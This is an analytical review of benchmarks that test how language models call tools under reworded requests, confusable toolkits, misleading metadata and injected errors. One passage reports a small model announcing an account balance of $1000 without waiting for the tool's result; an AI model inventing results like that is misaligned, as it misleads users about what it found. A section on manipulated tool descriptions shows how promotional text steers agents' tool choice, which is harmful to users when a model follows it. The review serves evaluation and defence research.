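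The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and probably closer to the first case if the researchers are right. But a value mismatch can be a real error, such as a wrong year or unit. The researchers neither reported how many mismatched values a person would have accepted nor re-scored the calls with a more lenient grader. They suggest matching by meaning but leave it to future work.

The problem also arises in other studies and with human answers. The students in *RoTBench* chose the right tool and the right arguments on 88.6% of the clean items, but filled in all the values correctly on only 74.3%. Ye and colleagues compared each value with a single correct one, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) lists exact-match constraints among the reasons graders and human experts disagreed on 92 of 496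 tasks from BFCL and three other benchmarks.

It isn't always obvious which values a grader should accept. One weather service might accept "Miami, FL" while another needs coordinates. Lu and colleagues treat converting a value to the form a tool requires as a separate skill, and test it with tasks such as turning "this Friday" into a date. A model that passes "this Friday" to a tool that needs a date has made a real mistake. In the humidity item, nothing suggests that the tool can't handle "FL", since the grader accepts "FL" on its own. But AST matching never runs the tool, so the only evidence of what the tool can handle is its description and the answer list.

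Later projects have used a language model to make the comparison. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) instructs its judge to treat "NYC" and "New York" as equivalent and to consider whether the two calls name the same tool and would give the user the same result. A lenient judge might accept calls that merely look sensible. *PluginEval* (2026) guards against this by having its judge compare each call with a reference call that a person has verified. The judge may use the request to decide whether two values mean the same thing, but it may not add its own requirements or pass a call just because it seems plausible.

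An evaluator who wants to keep AST matching could instead require the rewording to copy every name, number and date exactly as it appears in the original. A program could easily check this. The test would no longer cover users who abbreviate place names, but any remaining drop in score would be much harder to attribute to notation.

### Rewording under other graders

If the answer lists caused most of the drop, rewording should lower scores less in tests that compare argument values less strictly. Huang and colleagues ran such a test in 2024, using GPT-3.5 to shorten or lengthen requests without changing their meaning. They counted a task as solved if the model used all the required tools. They made eight comparisons, covering two models, two sets of tasks and two kinds of rewriting. Success fell by 2 to 4.5 points in seven of them. In the eighth, where DeepSeek received longer requests,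 it fell by nine points, the only statistically significant drop.

The same study also enlarged the toolkits, again in eight comparisons. Success fell by 5.9 points on average, compared with 3.9 for rewriting, and five of the drops were significant. With a grader that checks tools rather than values, extra tools therefore lowered success more than rewording did, the reverse of the IBM result. The comparison is only rough, because the tasks needed several steps and the models were weak (neither solved more than 55% of the unchanged tasks). Still, the result fits the IBM researchers' explanation. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that typos and rewordings lowered scores by less than five points on average.

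Wording can still matter for reasons unrelated to notation. In *NESTOOLS*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested requests that need a chain of calls, where one call uses the result of another. They removed connecting phrases such as "then" and "after that", which they considered irrelevant to the meaning. The average score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 51.3 to 47.8. Its score for filling in ordinary arguments hardly changed (47.5 to 46.5), but its score for putting the calls in the right order fell from 47.3 to 41.0. The model had apparently used these phrases to work out the sequence. One could argue that the edit wasn't harmless, because it made the requests less clear.

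The most recent test, *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026), measures how well models turn a request into a command for one of 1,642 security tools on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. Its grader splits the command into parts and treats different spellings of an option, such as `-p` and `--port`, as the same. The total score is the average of the scores for the tool, the option names, and standalone values such as a file name or an address.

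The researchers rewrote the requests in three styles. Paraphrases use synonyms and different phrasing, informal requests sound like conversation, and messy ones have bad grammar, missing words and some wrong words. The table shows the average change in the total score, in percentage points, for eight model configurations. The rows differ in how much information about the tools the model received.

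| What the model received | Paraphrased | Informal | Messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | +0.61 | −0.55 | −3.20 |
| Request and 20 tool names | +0.22 | −0.48 | −1.40 |
| Request, tool names and manuals | −0.09 | −0.28 | −1.07 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference. The last row is the closest to BFCL because the model also sees descriptions of the tools, and the average change there was less than a tenth of a point. Messy requests consistently lowered scores. When the model had only the request, all eight configurations scored lower, with drops ranging from 1.98 points to more than four. The drops were smaller when the model also had manuals, perhaps because a model that can look up the options depends less on the exact words of the request. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since a wrong word can change what a request means.

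These results are reassuring about paraphrases, but the total score gives partial credit, so a command with the right tool and one wrong value still earns most of the points. The score also ignores the values attached to options. In a command like `nmap -p 80 10.0.0.5`, it would check the tool, the `-p` and the address, but not the port number 80. Li and colleagues use a stricter measure elsewhere in the paper that requires the whole command to be right, but they published only total scores for the three styles. If paraphrasing mainly causes mistakes in option values, the total score would miss them.

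### Failures with larger toolkits

The drops from extra tools in the IBM study are smaller than those from rewording, but they are better evidence about the models. The request is unchanged, so the answer list fits it as well as before, and new wording can't explain why a model starts giving a value that isn't on the list.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor describe several kinds of failure. Some models chose the wrong tool, or chose the right one and filled in its arguments wrongly. Others made two calls where one was enough. The mix varied a lot between models:

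| Model | Wrong syntax | Wrong tool | Wrong number of calls | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 23% | 46% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 9% | 50% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 42% | 0% | 32% |

These percentages describe too few failures to support strong conclusions. Qwen2.5-72B failed only seven of the 200 items with larger toolkits, so its 29% and 71% must represent two wrong tools and five wrong values. One more failure of either kind would shift the percentages noticeably.

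The paper's example of a wrong tool choice involves a request for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League. The reference answer is `sports_ranking("Manchester United", "premier league")`. Given the larger toolkit, a model instead called `football_league.ranking("premier league")`, which returns the whole league table. The researchers rightly call the first tool more appropriate, since it returns exactly what the user asked for. But the league table also contains Manchester United's position, so an agent could read it off and give the user the same answer.

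So even this failure depends partly on how strict the grader is. It also shows a gap in the procedure for adding tools. The prompt specified new requests for which the original function would be "not fully appropriate", and vice versa, which allows a new tool that is slightly worse for the original request but can still fulfill it. The similarity filter wouldn't reliably catch this. The NBA item may have the same problem. Its request is for the most points by one player in a single game, and one of the added tools, `basketball.records_history`, might be able to look up that record, depending on its arguments.

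Some of the drops are also too small to distinguish from chance. With larger toolkits, Qwen2.5-72B had a net loss of two items, DeepSeek-V2.5 three, o1-mini four and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five. None of these four drops would be significant at the 5% level in an exact McNemar test, even if no failures became passes, because significance requires a net loss of at least six items. The two Llama models each had a net loss of eight, which is significant only if no more than two failures became passes. The paper reports that this happened in a few cases, but does not give the number for each model.

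The stronger evidence is that every model's score fell, two of them clearly. Granite 3.1 8B, the smallest of the models whose size is public, lost 15 items overall, and GPT-4o-mini lost 11. But the models all faced the same added tools, so a few badly chosen tools could have lowered every score.

The study has other limits. It uses a single dataset and adds only related tools, leaving unrelated ones for later work. All nine models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's best models would do. Every item is a single turn, so the model never sees the result of its call. In a longer task, a model that picked the wrong tool might notice the mistake from the output and try another.

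## Perturbations based on failures in deployed software

The IBM researchers varied wording and toolkits because developers have little control over either. Zhou and colleagues instead tied each of the 22 types of perturbation in their benchmark, AgentRobustBench (May 2026), to a fault reported in real agent software or to a published study.

The 199 clean items are single-turn tasks from five older benchmarks: 74 from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from BFCL, and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. Applying each change wherever it fits produced 3,522 perturbed items. Programs grade the outputs using rules specific to each source benchmark. Before grading, a parser tries a long list of output formats so that a model doesn't fail for writing a correct call in an unusual style.

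### From bug reports to tests

Most of the reports come from GitHub, where programmers share code and users report problems as "issues". In one issue, a user of LlamaIndex, a library for building agents, mistyped a name in a request. The model called a nonexistent tool whose name contained the typo, and the program crashed. In another, OpenAI's software kit for agents froze when two MCP servers offered tools with the same name. The description of a log-search tool from Grafana gave "1h ago" as a time, so models sent "1h ago", which the tool couldn't parse.

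Zhou and colleagues reopened every issue they cite to check that it fits the perturbation. They replaced two that didn't, one of which was about a bug in an evaluation's scoring program. They acknowledge that for four types, no single issue matches the test exactly. Several types share an issue, so the 22 types are based on 14 different issues.

A bug report shows that a fault occurred at least once, but not how often it occurs. The number of perturbed items of each type depends on how many clean items the change can apply to, not on how common the fault is. A model's average over all the perturbed items therefore doesn't predict how often it would fail in use.

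Surveys of public tools better show how common some of these conditions are. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 MCP servers in 2025 and found name collisions between 775 tools. The name "search" alone appeared on 32 servers. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, analysed the descriptions of 367,174 MCP tools. Of these, 169 were called `send_email`, and they had 78 different sets of arguments. Such overlaps cause trouble only when one agent has both tools, and neither survey measured how often that happens.

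Some of the tests also differ from the reports behind them. The timeout issue concerns a setting in LangChain, another agent library. LangChain's client for OpenAI models sets no time limit on requests by default, according to *Agent stalling and LLM response not returning anything*, a thread on LangChain's forum. If no reply comes, the program waits, and the model has nothing to respond to. This has to be fixed in the software. For example, a LangChain support page describes a default limit of 120 seconds without new content in a streamed reply. AgentRobustBench instead sends the model a message that its tool has timed out and checks what the model does next. That is worth testing, but a model that passes the test would not have prevented the reported failure. The server-error test also differs from its source report, in which the failure occurred in vLLM, the program running the model during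 a BFCL evaluation, rather than in a tool.

### Results for the four groups

Zhou and colleagues sort the 22 types into four groups, which in plain words are:

- **Noisy text** (four types): typos in the request, or a rewording of the request, the tool descriptions or the argument descriptions.
- **Confusable tools** (six types): in five types, a second tool has the same name as the correct one but lacks a description or arguments, or has wrong ones. The remaining type adds related tools with different names.
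- **Misleading metadata** (six types): a near-copy of the correct tool joins the toolkit, and the tools advertise costs or response times.
- **Returned errors** (six types): the model's first call brings back an error message instead of a result. The model gets one more turn, in which it has to make the correct call.

The table gives three of the 21 models and the average of all of them. The last four columns are drops in percentage points.

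| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Noisy text | Confusable tools | Misleading metadata | Returned errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 50.2% | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 52.4% | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 50.8% | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| Average of 21 | 66.3% | 44.1% | 2.7 | 15.0 | 40.8 | 29.3 |

Larger models generally had higher clean scores but not reliably smaller drops. Misleading metadata lowered the score of LoopTool-32B (32 billion parameters) by 50.9 points and that of LoopTool-8B by 42.9, while returned errors lowered them by 39.6 and 29.6 points. For Qwen3, the drop from returned errors was 29.3 points at 8B, 25.0 at 14B and 37.7 at 32B. Size did seem to help with confusable tools, where the 32B version had a smaller drop than the 8B version in all three families that include both. Despite its larger drops, LoopTool-32B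 still passed slightly more of the perturbed items than LoopTool-8B (50.8% against 47.6%) because its clean score was higher.

All of the 21 models except OpenAI's o4-mini are small, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and openly available. Two are the researchers' own, trained on perturbed examples. The researchers ran the Qwen3 models, and the models built on them, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any of these.

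**Noisy text.** Typos lowered scores more than the other three changes in this group, a difference not visible in the group's small average. They lowered every model's score, by 7.7 points on average and by as much as 13.1. Rewording the request lowered scores by about two points, and rewording the descriptions lowered them by less than one.

With only 199 items, the published 95% intervals are about ±7 points for the group and ±9 for a single type, so a drop of two or three points for one model is indistinguishable from zero. The typo result is more convincing because all 21 scores fell. However, the models all faced the same misspelt requests, and at least one typo garbled a name that the model had to copy.

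One failure after a tool's description was reworded is debatable. A user wanted to book a meeting with all Tencent employees who weren't travelling, but the only real tool listed an organisation's members. With the original description, a 3B model called that tool and passed. With the new one, it generated a reply that the tool couldn't filter by travel, which was true of both versions, and failed because it made no call.

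**Confusable tools.** Giving models two tools with the same name lowered scores by about 17 points on average, but many deployed models never face this situation. Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference*, a companion to the survey, points out that model providers' interfaces reject requests containing two tools with the same name. Client programs such as Claude Code add a prefix to each tool's name to avoid the clash. The same-name tests therefore apply mainly to systems that paste tool descriptions into the prompt as ordinary text.

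Related tools with different names are more realistic, and adding them lowers scores by 8.5 points on average. The drop was only 3.5 points in the IBM study, but the models here are also weaker on the whole. Some added tools may again have been reasonable choices. For example, one BFCL request is for the type of a gene mutation, and the enlarged toolkit contains both the correct `mutation_type.find` and `mutation_type.annotate`, whose annotation might well include the type.

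Another weakness of the drops for most types in this group is that the clean and perturbed scores cover different items. The clean score uses all 199 items, but judging by the published percentages, the same-name tests use only 125 to 133, because the change doesn't fit the rest. If those items are easier or harder than average, that also affects the drop. MUA-RL-32B, for example, passed 68.3% of the clean items but 74.0% of the items in one same-name test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tool sometimes helps a model tell the tools apart, but this model may instead have found the items in that test easier. Comparing each perturbed item with its own original would distinguish between these explanations.

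**Returned errors.** According to Zhou and colleagues, scores vary less between types of error than between models. Their detailed results suggest otherwise:

| Error message | Average drop, 21 models | Drop for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable response | 14 | 4.0 |
| Timeout | 15 | 8.5 |
| Server error | 23 | 9.5 |
| Response in the wrong format | 30 | 18.6 |
| Rate limit exceeded | 43 | 63.8 |
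| Credentials rejected | 49 | 61.3 |

For o4-mini, about three quarters of the group's drop comes from rate limits and rejected credentials, the two errors that an immediate retry is least likely to fix. Not retrying may therefore have been the right response in some of the cases counted as failures.

Other failures are plainly bad. A user asked a 3B model for an account balance and supplied the necessary token. When the call timed out, the model asked the user for the token again. In the clean run of the same item, the model made the correct call but then announced a balance of $1000 without waiting for a result. The grader checks only the call, so the item counts as a pass.

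That model failed 808 of the items in which a call returned an error. It made no second call in 47% of these cases and a wrong one in the other 53%, typically calling the same tool with slightly changed arguments.

Real errors can be harder to handle than the ones in the test, where the error always disappears after one attempt and the message says clearly what went wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran the same 3B model in a variant where the timeout could recur up to three times, and its success rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Microsoft found that many servers don't mark their errors at all. Of 5,983 tool results without an error flag, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 were in fact errors. One web-search tool's entire message was "error: job". (The survey made its calls automatically and without logging in to services, which probably raised the number of errors.)

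### When two tools can do the job

Misleading metadata caused the largest drops, but this group also has the most doubtful reference answers. For four of the six types, the examples add a preference to the request, such as "Please use a cost-effective option", and a near-copy of the correct tool to the toolkit. The copy's name has a suffix that suggests the preferred quality, like `_Budget` or `_Fast`, in two of these types and a neutral `_1` in the other two.

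The advertised costs and times determine whether these items have a single right answer. Zhou and colleagues report that models often picked the copy with the attractive name although its description listed a higher cost. In that case, the original is clearly the better choice and picking the copy is a mistake. But in their overview of the perturbations, they write that the correct tool has the misleading description. If that description misstated the tool's cost, a model would have no way to know. The examples in the appendix list the tools' names but not the cost text, so they don't resolve this.

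The comparison of suffixes supports the idea that names mislead models. Scores fell by about 36 points on average with the suggestive suffixes and by about 26 with the neutral one. The suffix made little difference for o4-mini.

The remaining two types are harder to defend. They add a tool with an abbreviated name and make it the new reference answer, while the original tool stays in the toolkit. For example, one item asks for the capital of Brazil, and with the clean toolkit the correct call is `country_info.capital(country="Brazil")`. The perturbed toolkit keeps that tool and adds `cou_info.cap`. A model that makes the original call now fails, because only a call to `cou_info.cap` passes.

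Zhou and colleagues see this as name bias, because the model chose the tool with the obvious name and apparently ignored the descriptions. But the user makes the same request as in the clean item, without mentioning cost or speed, so the original tool can provide everything the user asked for, however the new one is described. The appendix's other example of this kind, with `mut_type.find` and `mutation_type.find`, has the same problem. If these examples are typical, the tests mostly measure whether a model switches from a good tool to one with a worse name.

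The two abbreviated types strongly affect the results. They account for 288 of the 696 items with misleading metadata, and no model passed more than 22% of either type. The next table shows them separately from the other four, with all figures given as drops in percentage points.

| Model | All six types | Without abbreviated names | Abbreviated names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 32.6 | 13.3 | 60.1 |
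| Qwen3-32B | 36.6 | 20.7 | 59.1 |
| LoopTool-32B | 50.9 | 40.6 | 65.4 |
| Average of 21 | 41 | 31 | 55 |

Without the abbreviated names, the average drop is still large, at about 31 points, but o4-mini's is only 13. The differences between models also become clearer. LoopTool-32B loses three times as many points as o4-mini, compared with about one and a half times as many with all six types. These drops also compare different sets of items, since the four remaining types seem to cover only 102 items each.

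The abbreviated names also undermine the one test of combined changes. When Zhou and colleagues added a typo to requests that already had misleading metadata, the 3B model's accuracy stayed at 6.9%, the same as its score on one of the abbreviated types. Its accuracy was already so low that the test can't show whether the two problems compound.

### How descriptions change a model's choice

When two tools do the same job, it makes more sense to ask which one a model prefers than whether its choice is correct. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied these preferences in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, using BFCL items that have only one tool. They duplicated the tool, added a 1 to one copy's name and a 2 to the other's, and edited the description of one copy.

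The order of the tools had a strong effect even before any editing, when their descriptions were identical. GPT-4.1 correctly called the tool listed first in 80.2% of items and the one listed second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second tool correctly. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders.

The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool and the original one. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because a model may call both.

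| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective one, to be used whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Says it is actively maintained | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Says Google developed it | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| Says over 100,000 users trust it | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
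| Rewrites the text in a professional tone | 50.6% / 45.7% | 37.4% / 38.0% |
| Combines six edits | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

Adding one sentence led models to use the edited tool more than seven times as often as the otherwise identical original, and combining the edits raised this to 11 or 12 times. In a wider test with ten models, o4-mini reacted most strongly to the assertive sentence, using the edited tool correctly in 87.2% of cases and the original in none.

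An ordinary leaderboard would barely show any of this. GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly in 81.0% of the items when the descriptions were identical and in 78.9% when one included the assertive sentence. The model's choice of tool still matters to users if the tools differ in price, quality or trustworthiness. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording won't solve the problem, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving models a record of how each tool has performed.

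Zhou and colleagues cite this study as evidence that paraphrasing a tool's description can change how often models select the tool by a factor of ten, but the large effects came from adding new claims. Edits that changed only the tone, which were the closest to a paraphrase, had little effect on either model. Similarly, rewording tool descriptions made almost no difference in AgentRobustBench's own results.

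*BiasBusters* (2025) later found that models choose between equivalent tools mainly by the meaning of their descriptions, and that promotional wording has little consistent influence. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier study, in which milder advertising, such as user numbers, had modest effects on GPT-4.1 and almost none on Qwen2.5-7B. The most effective sentence in that study also told the model to call the tool whenever possible.

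Li, Qiao and Gao ran a similar experiment on five newer models in August and September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. They varied the names, descriptions and arguments of equivalent tools one at a time, and found that the arguments had the largest and most consistent effect. When one of two email tools called its recipient field `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool only 1–10% of the time, compared with 35–51% when the field was called `receiver`. Li and colleagues think `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, not an email address, which would make avoiding the tool fairly sensible. When the request included copying in another person, which only one tool could do, all five models selected that tool, even when it was listed second.

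## Locating the step at which a tool call fails

A model can fail at a tool call by choosing the wrong tool, giving the right tool the wrong values, or misreading the result of a correct call. AgentRobustBench grades only the call. ToolRobustBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in August 2026, also grades what the model does with the result, and its scorer is designed to identify the earliest step that failed.

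### 48 requests and their variants

The benchmark's tools are 40 small programs written for it, which do things like convert currencies, search files and track orders. They are deterministic, so the same call always returns the same result. The main experiment uses 16 of these tools and 48 starting requests, three for each tool.

In one item, a user wants to travel from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks which way to go, not just how long it will take. The wording matters because the toolkit contains two similar tools, `calculate_route` and `estimate_travel_time`, which take the same arguments. The reference call is `calculate_route(origin="hotel", target="expo", profile="metro")`, which returns a distance of 9 km and a duration of 22 minutes.

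Zheng and colleagues change such items at four points:

- The tool interface: new tool names, vaguer descriptions, or neighbouring tools that look more alike.
- The request: indirect wording, missing details, distracting context, or contradictory instructions.
- The returned result: renamed or rearranged fields, missing fields, wrong values, or several competing answers.
- The runtime: an unavailable service, conflicting attempts at the same call, or a vague error report.

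The 14 types of change each have a light, medium and heavy version. A light change to a tool's name replaces it with another readable name, while stronger changes replace it with something like an internal code. Heavy versions often combine several edits. Every edit has a strength score, and a program rejects any set of templates whose scores don't rise from light to heavy.

Each of the seven models attempted the 48 clean requests once for each of the four groups, plus every perturbed version:

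$$7 \times (4 \times 48 + 14 \times 3 \times 48) = 15{,}456 \text{ records}.$$

The large number of records comes from a small number of requests, so one badly written request would affect 42 perturbed items for every model.

When the tool interface or the request changes, the model only has to make the right call. When the result or the runtime changes, the model makes the call, receives the altered result or error, and then has to recover the right answer. For runtime faults, it must also state whether the call succeeded, what kind of failure occurred, and whether a retry makes sense. The item counts as a pass only if all of these match the reference.

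### Models handle odd tool names better than bad results

| Model | Clean | Interface | Request | Runtime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96.8% | 78.5% | 74.5% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.6% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4% | 85.6% | 78.1% | 70.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 100% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 90.0% | 74.8% | 63.7% | 48.1% |
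| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.7% | 95.8% | 78.3% | 61.6% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 64.8% | 42.0% |
| Average | 97.9% | 91.8% | 77.3% | 68.8% | 45.5% |

Three models score perfectly on clean items, so a leaderboard based only on those items would rank them equal. When results are altered, their scores range from 38.0% to 56.8%. Every model scored lowest on items with altered results, which account for about half of all failures on perturbed items.

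DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 98–100% in three of its clean runs but only 75% in the one that serves as the baseline for altered results. Measured against that baseline, its drop on altered results is about 43 points, not the 61 that the table suggests.

Missing fields were by far the hardest change, with an average success rate of 14.2%. Renaming or rearranging fields removes no information, yet models still succeeded only 46.0% of the time, which is surprisingly low for models this capable. Strict matching may explain this if it fails models that report the right values under the new field names, but the published results don't show whether it does.

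Heavier changes usually reduced success more. Across all groups, the success rate fell from 86.9% with light changes to 72.4% with medium and 49.1% with heavy ones. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which handled 43.1% of the medium runtime faults but 55.6% of the heavy ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an explicit failure can be easier to recognise than an ambiguous mix of old and new data.

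### Tracing an error back to its source

A mistake early in a call can show up later as a different mistake. In a made-up example with two of the benchmark's tools, a user asks where an order is, and the reference call passes the order number to `track_order`. Because the tool names are confusing, the model calls `lookup_product` instead and passes a product name. The argument is wrong compared with the reference call, but better instructions for filling in arguments wouldn't help, because the model had already chosen the wrong tool.

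The scorer handles such cases with fixed rules. It runs a series of checks, from whether there is a call to whether the final answer is right, and labels the visible error. Each group of perturbations has a list of errors it should cause directly and a list of possible knock-on errors. If the visible error is on the knock-on list, the scorer traces it to the earliest step that could have caused it. In the example, it would record a wrong argument as the symptom and a wrong tool as the source.

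This method works only in an experiment, because its rules depend on what the evaluator changed. In a deployed agent, nobody knows in advance whether the problem started with the tool names, the request or the service. The rules also steer the scorer towards the source their designers expected. This makes it less impressive that the scorer traced 97.6% of the failures after runtime faults to a runtime failure.

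Some published results are hard to reconcile with the explanation of the method. The scorer traced 63.8% of the failures after runtime faults to an error other than the visible one, the highest share of any group. Zheng and colleagues explain this by saying that runtime feedback comes late and can expose earlier mistakes in choosing a tool or filling in arguments. If so, the scorer should record those mistakes as the sources, but in this group it almost never does. For changed interfaces, the share is 35.2%. This is also puzzling, because the scorer checks the tool before the arguments, so a wrong tool should usually be visible without tracing.

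The leaderboard gives "incorrect argument" as the main failure for all seven models, but this label also covers failures that occur after the model has made its call. Of the failures with altered results, 91.7% have this label, which presumably refers to a wrong value in the answer that the model extracts from the result. A developer who read only the leaderboard might try to fix how the model makes calls, even if the problem is how it reads results.

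To check the tracing, Zheng and colleagues examined 98 failures to see whether correcting the step they had identified would produce a pass. It would in 71 cases (72.4%). However, 48 of the 98 failures involved only one error, so correcting it was certain to produce a pass, and another 22 involved several independent errors, so correcting one could not be enough. The check is informative only for the remaining 28, where the scorer had traced a knock-on error to its source, and 23 of those recovered.

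This is decent support for the method in general, but none of the runtime failures recovered after the correction, because they also need a judgement that it doesn't supply. Based on the published rates, runtime faults account for about 600 of the roughly 800 failures that the scorer traced back. The check therefore provides little evidence about the group where tracing matters most.

A person also reviewed 30 deliberately ambiguous cases and agreed with 74.2% of the scorer's labels. In the larger blind audit of 140 records, people agreed with 89.5% of the scorer's pass-or-fail verdicts, but that figure covers only 86 records. The other 54 were left out, apparently because the annotators couldn't tell whether the model had succeeded.

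### Two fixes for GPT-5.4 mini

A good diagnosis should predict which fixes will work. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 mini, the model that scored lowest on changed interfaces. It passed 21 of 30 changed-interface items, and all 30 after they added a clear alias next to each altered tool name. This improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.004).

The aliases largely undo the perturbation, so the result mainly confirms that the names caused the failures. It is still useful to developers, who can choose clear tool names or add aliases to obscure ones.

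For altered requests, the other fix was to instruct the model to reason step by step about the arguments. It passed 21 of 30 items both before and after. The researchers see this as evidence that the failures began with the choice of tool, as their labels indicated. They may well be right, but 30 items are too few to rule out a modest improvement. They also didn't test whether help with choosing a tool raises the score on these items, as it should if their explanation is correct.

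Predicting this result also didn't require tracing, since a simple count of visible errors would have suggested it. The scorer traced only 10.8% of the failures on altered requests to a source other than the visible error, and in most cases the visible error was already a wrong tool.

### When two things go wrong at once

Neither the IBM study nor AgentRobustBench could show whether perturbations compound. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of perturbations at medium and heavy severity, with 16 items for each combination of model, pair and severity. One pair combines similar tools with competing answers in the result, and another combines missing details in the request with an unstable runtime.

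Models generally succeeded less often with both changes than with the more damaging change alone, which the researchers describe as a negative interaction. But we should expect a lower score even if the two changes don't interact. Suppose one change makes a model fail 10% of items and the other makes it fail 40%. If the failures are unrelated, the model should pass about 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of items with both changes, compared with 60% for the more damaging change alone.

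The published averages allow a rough version of this calculation. In the table, the last two columns follow from the reported results by arithmetic.

| Severity | Both changes | More damaging change alone | Less damaging change alone | Expected if failures are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 44.8% | 62.1% | 88.7% | 55% |
| Heavy | 20.0% | 29.2% | 72.2% | 21% |

At medium severity, models did about ten points worse than unrelated failures would predict, so the changes may well have made each other worse. At heavy severity, the result is almost exactly what unrelated failures would produce. (The estimate multiplies averages over different pairs and models, so it could be off by a few points.)

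The changes probably interact differently in different pairs. Scores fell most when competing answers were combined with either similar tools or a contradictory request. Uncertainty about what the user wants would plausibly make it harder for a model to pick the right answer from several. Two combinations scored 11.4 and 7.7 points higher than the more damaging change in each pair did alone. With 16 items per model, such differences could be due to chance, and the researchers also mention differences between the items they compared.

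In selecting the five pairs, Zheng and colleagues left out those on which nearly every model scored close to zero, because these wouldn't distinguish between models. They also left out many combinations of altered results and runtime faults, because an error message can replace the result that the other change was supposed to alter. The averages therefore don't measure how models cope with a typical combination of problems.

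### Items with no recoverable answer

A harder item isn't necessarily a better test. For example, if the metro tool returns a record without its distance, the model can't work out the 9 km in the reference answer from that record. The best response would be to report the missing distance or call the tool again, but the grader would count reporting it as a failure.

Because models did so badly on items with missing fields, Zheng and colleagues checked those items in two ways. They counted the items that at least one of the seven models had solved, and they had a person judge from each altered result whether the original answer could be recovered fully, partly or not at all.

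| Severity | Solved by at least one model | Judged at least partly recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 23 of 48 (47.9%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Medium | 25 of 48 (52.1%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Heavy | 1 of 48 (2.1%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| All | 49 of 144 (34.0%) | 41 of 60 (68.3%) |

The researchers conclude that the failures reveal a gap between people and models, since humans could recover at least partial answers in 68.3% of cases while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in only 27.8%. The two numbers measure different things, because the human figure includes partly recoverable answers, while models get no credit for partial answers. The human judge also assessed whether recovery was possible and, as far as the published description goes, didn't have to produce the answer. However, the models had an advantage because they could also use the request and other context, while the judge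 assessed the altered result alone.

A fair comparison would give people the same items and information as the models and grade both sets of answers with the same program. Without that, or at least the number of fully recoverable answers, we can't tell how large the gap between people and models is. There may be a real gap for the light changes, where the person judged all 20 sampled items at least partly recoverable and no model solved more than half of the full set.

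For heavy changes, the audit suggests that most of the items are faulty. The person judged that not even part of the answer could be recovered in 13 of the 20. If these small samples are representative, about 46 of the 144 items with missing fields have no recoverable answer. The number of items solved by at least one model is a less reliable guide because it depends on which models were tested. Of the 49 solved items, 21 were solved only by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the count would have been 28 without it.

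The main result holds despite the faulty items. If all 46 were unsolvable and every model failed them, removing them would raise the average score on missing-field items from 14.2% to about 21%, and the average for all altered results from 45.5% to about 47%. Even without any missing-field items, the average for altered results would be about 56%, still well below the 68.8% for runtime faults.

The audit didn't cover other groups, which may contain similar problems. Success on altered requests fell from about 87% at medium severity to 49% at heavy severity. Some of those requests leave out details or contain contradictions. Each has an intended answer, but a person might reasonably ask a question before acting.

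### A rule that noisy tasks must stay solvable

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, made solvability a condition of the design. They altered user messages and tool results in longer tasks, including those of tau2-bench. A language model writes the alterations. The researchers adjusted its instructions, θ, to do as much damage as possible to a strong agent such as OpenAI's o3, provided the task could still be solved:

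$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \text{damage}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to the altered task being solvable}.$$

All models then received the same instructions. The condition prevents the most obvious shortcut, making a task harder by making it impossible. The method still searches for the most harmful alterations, so the results are closer to a stress test than to a forecast of ordinary performance.

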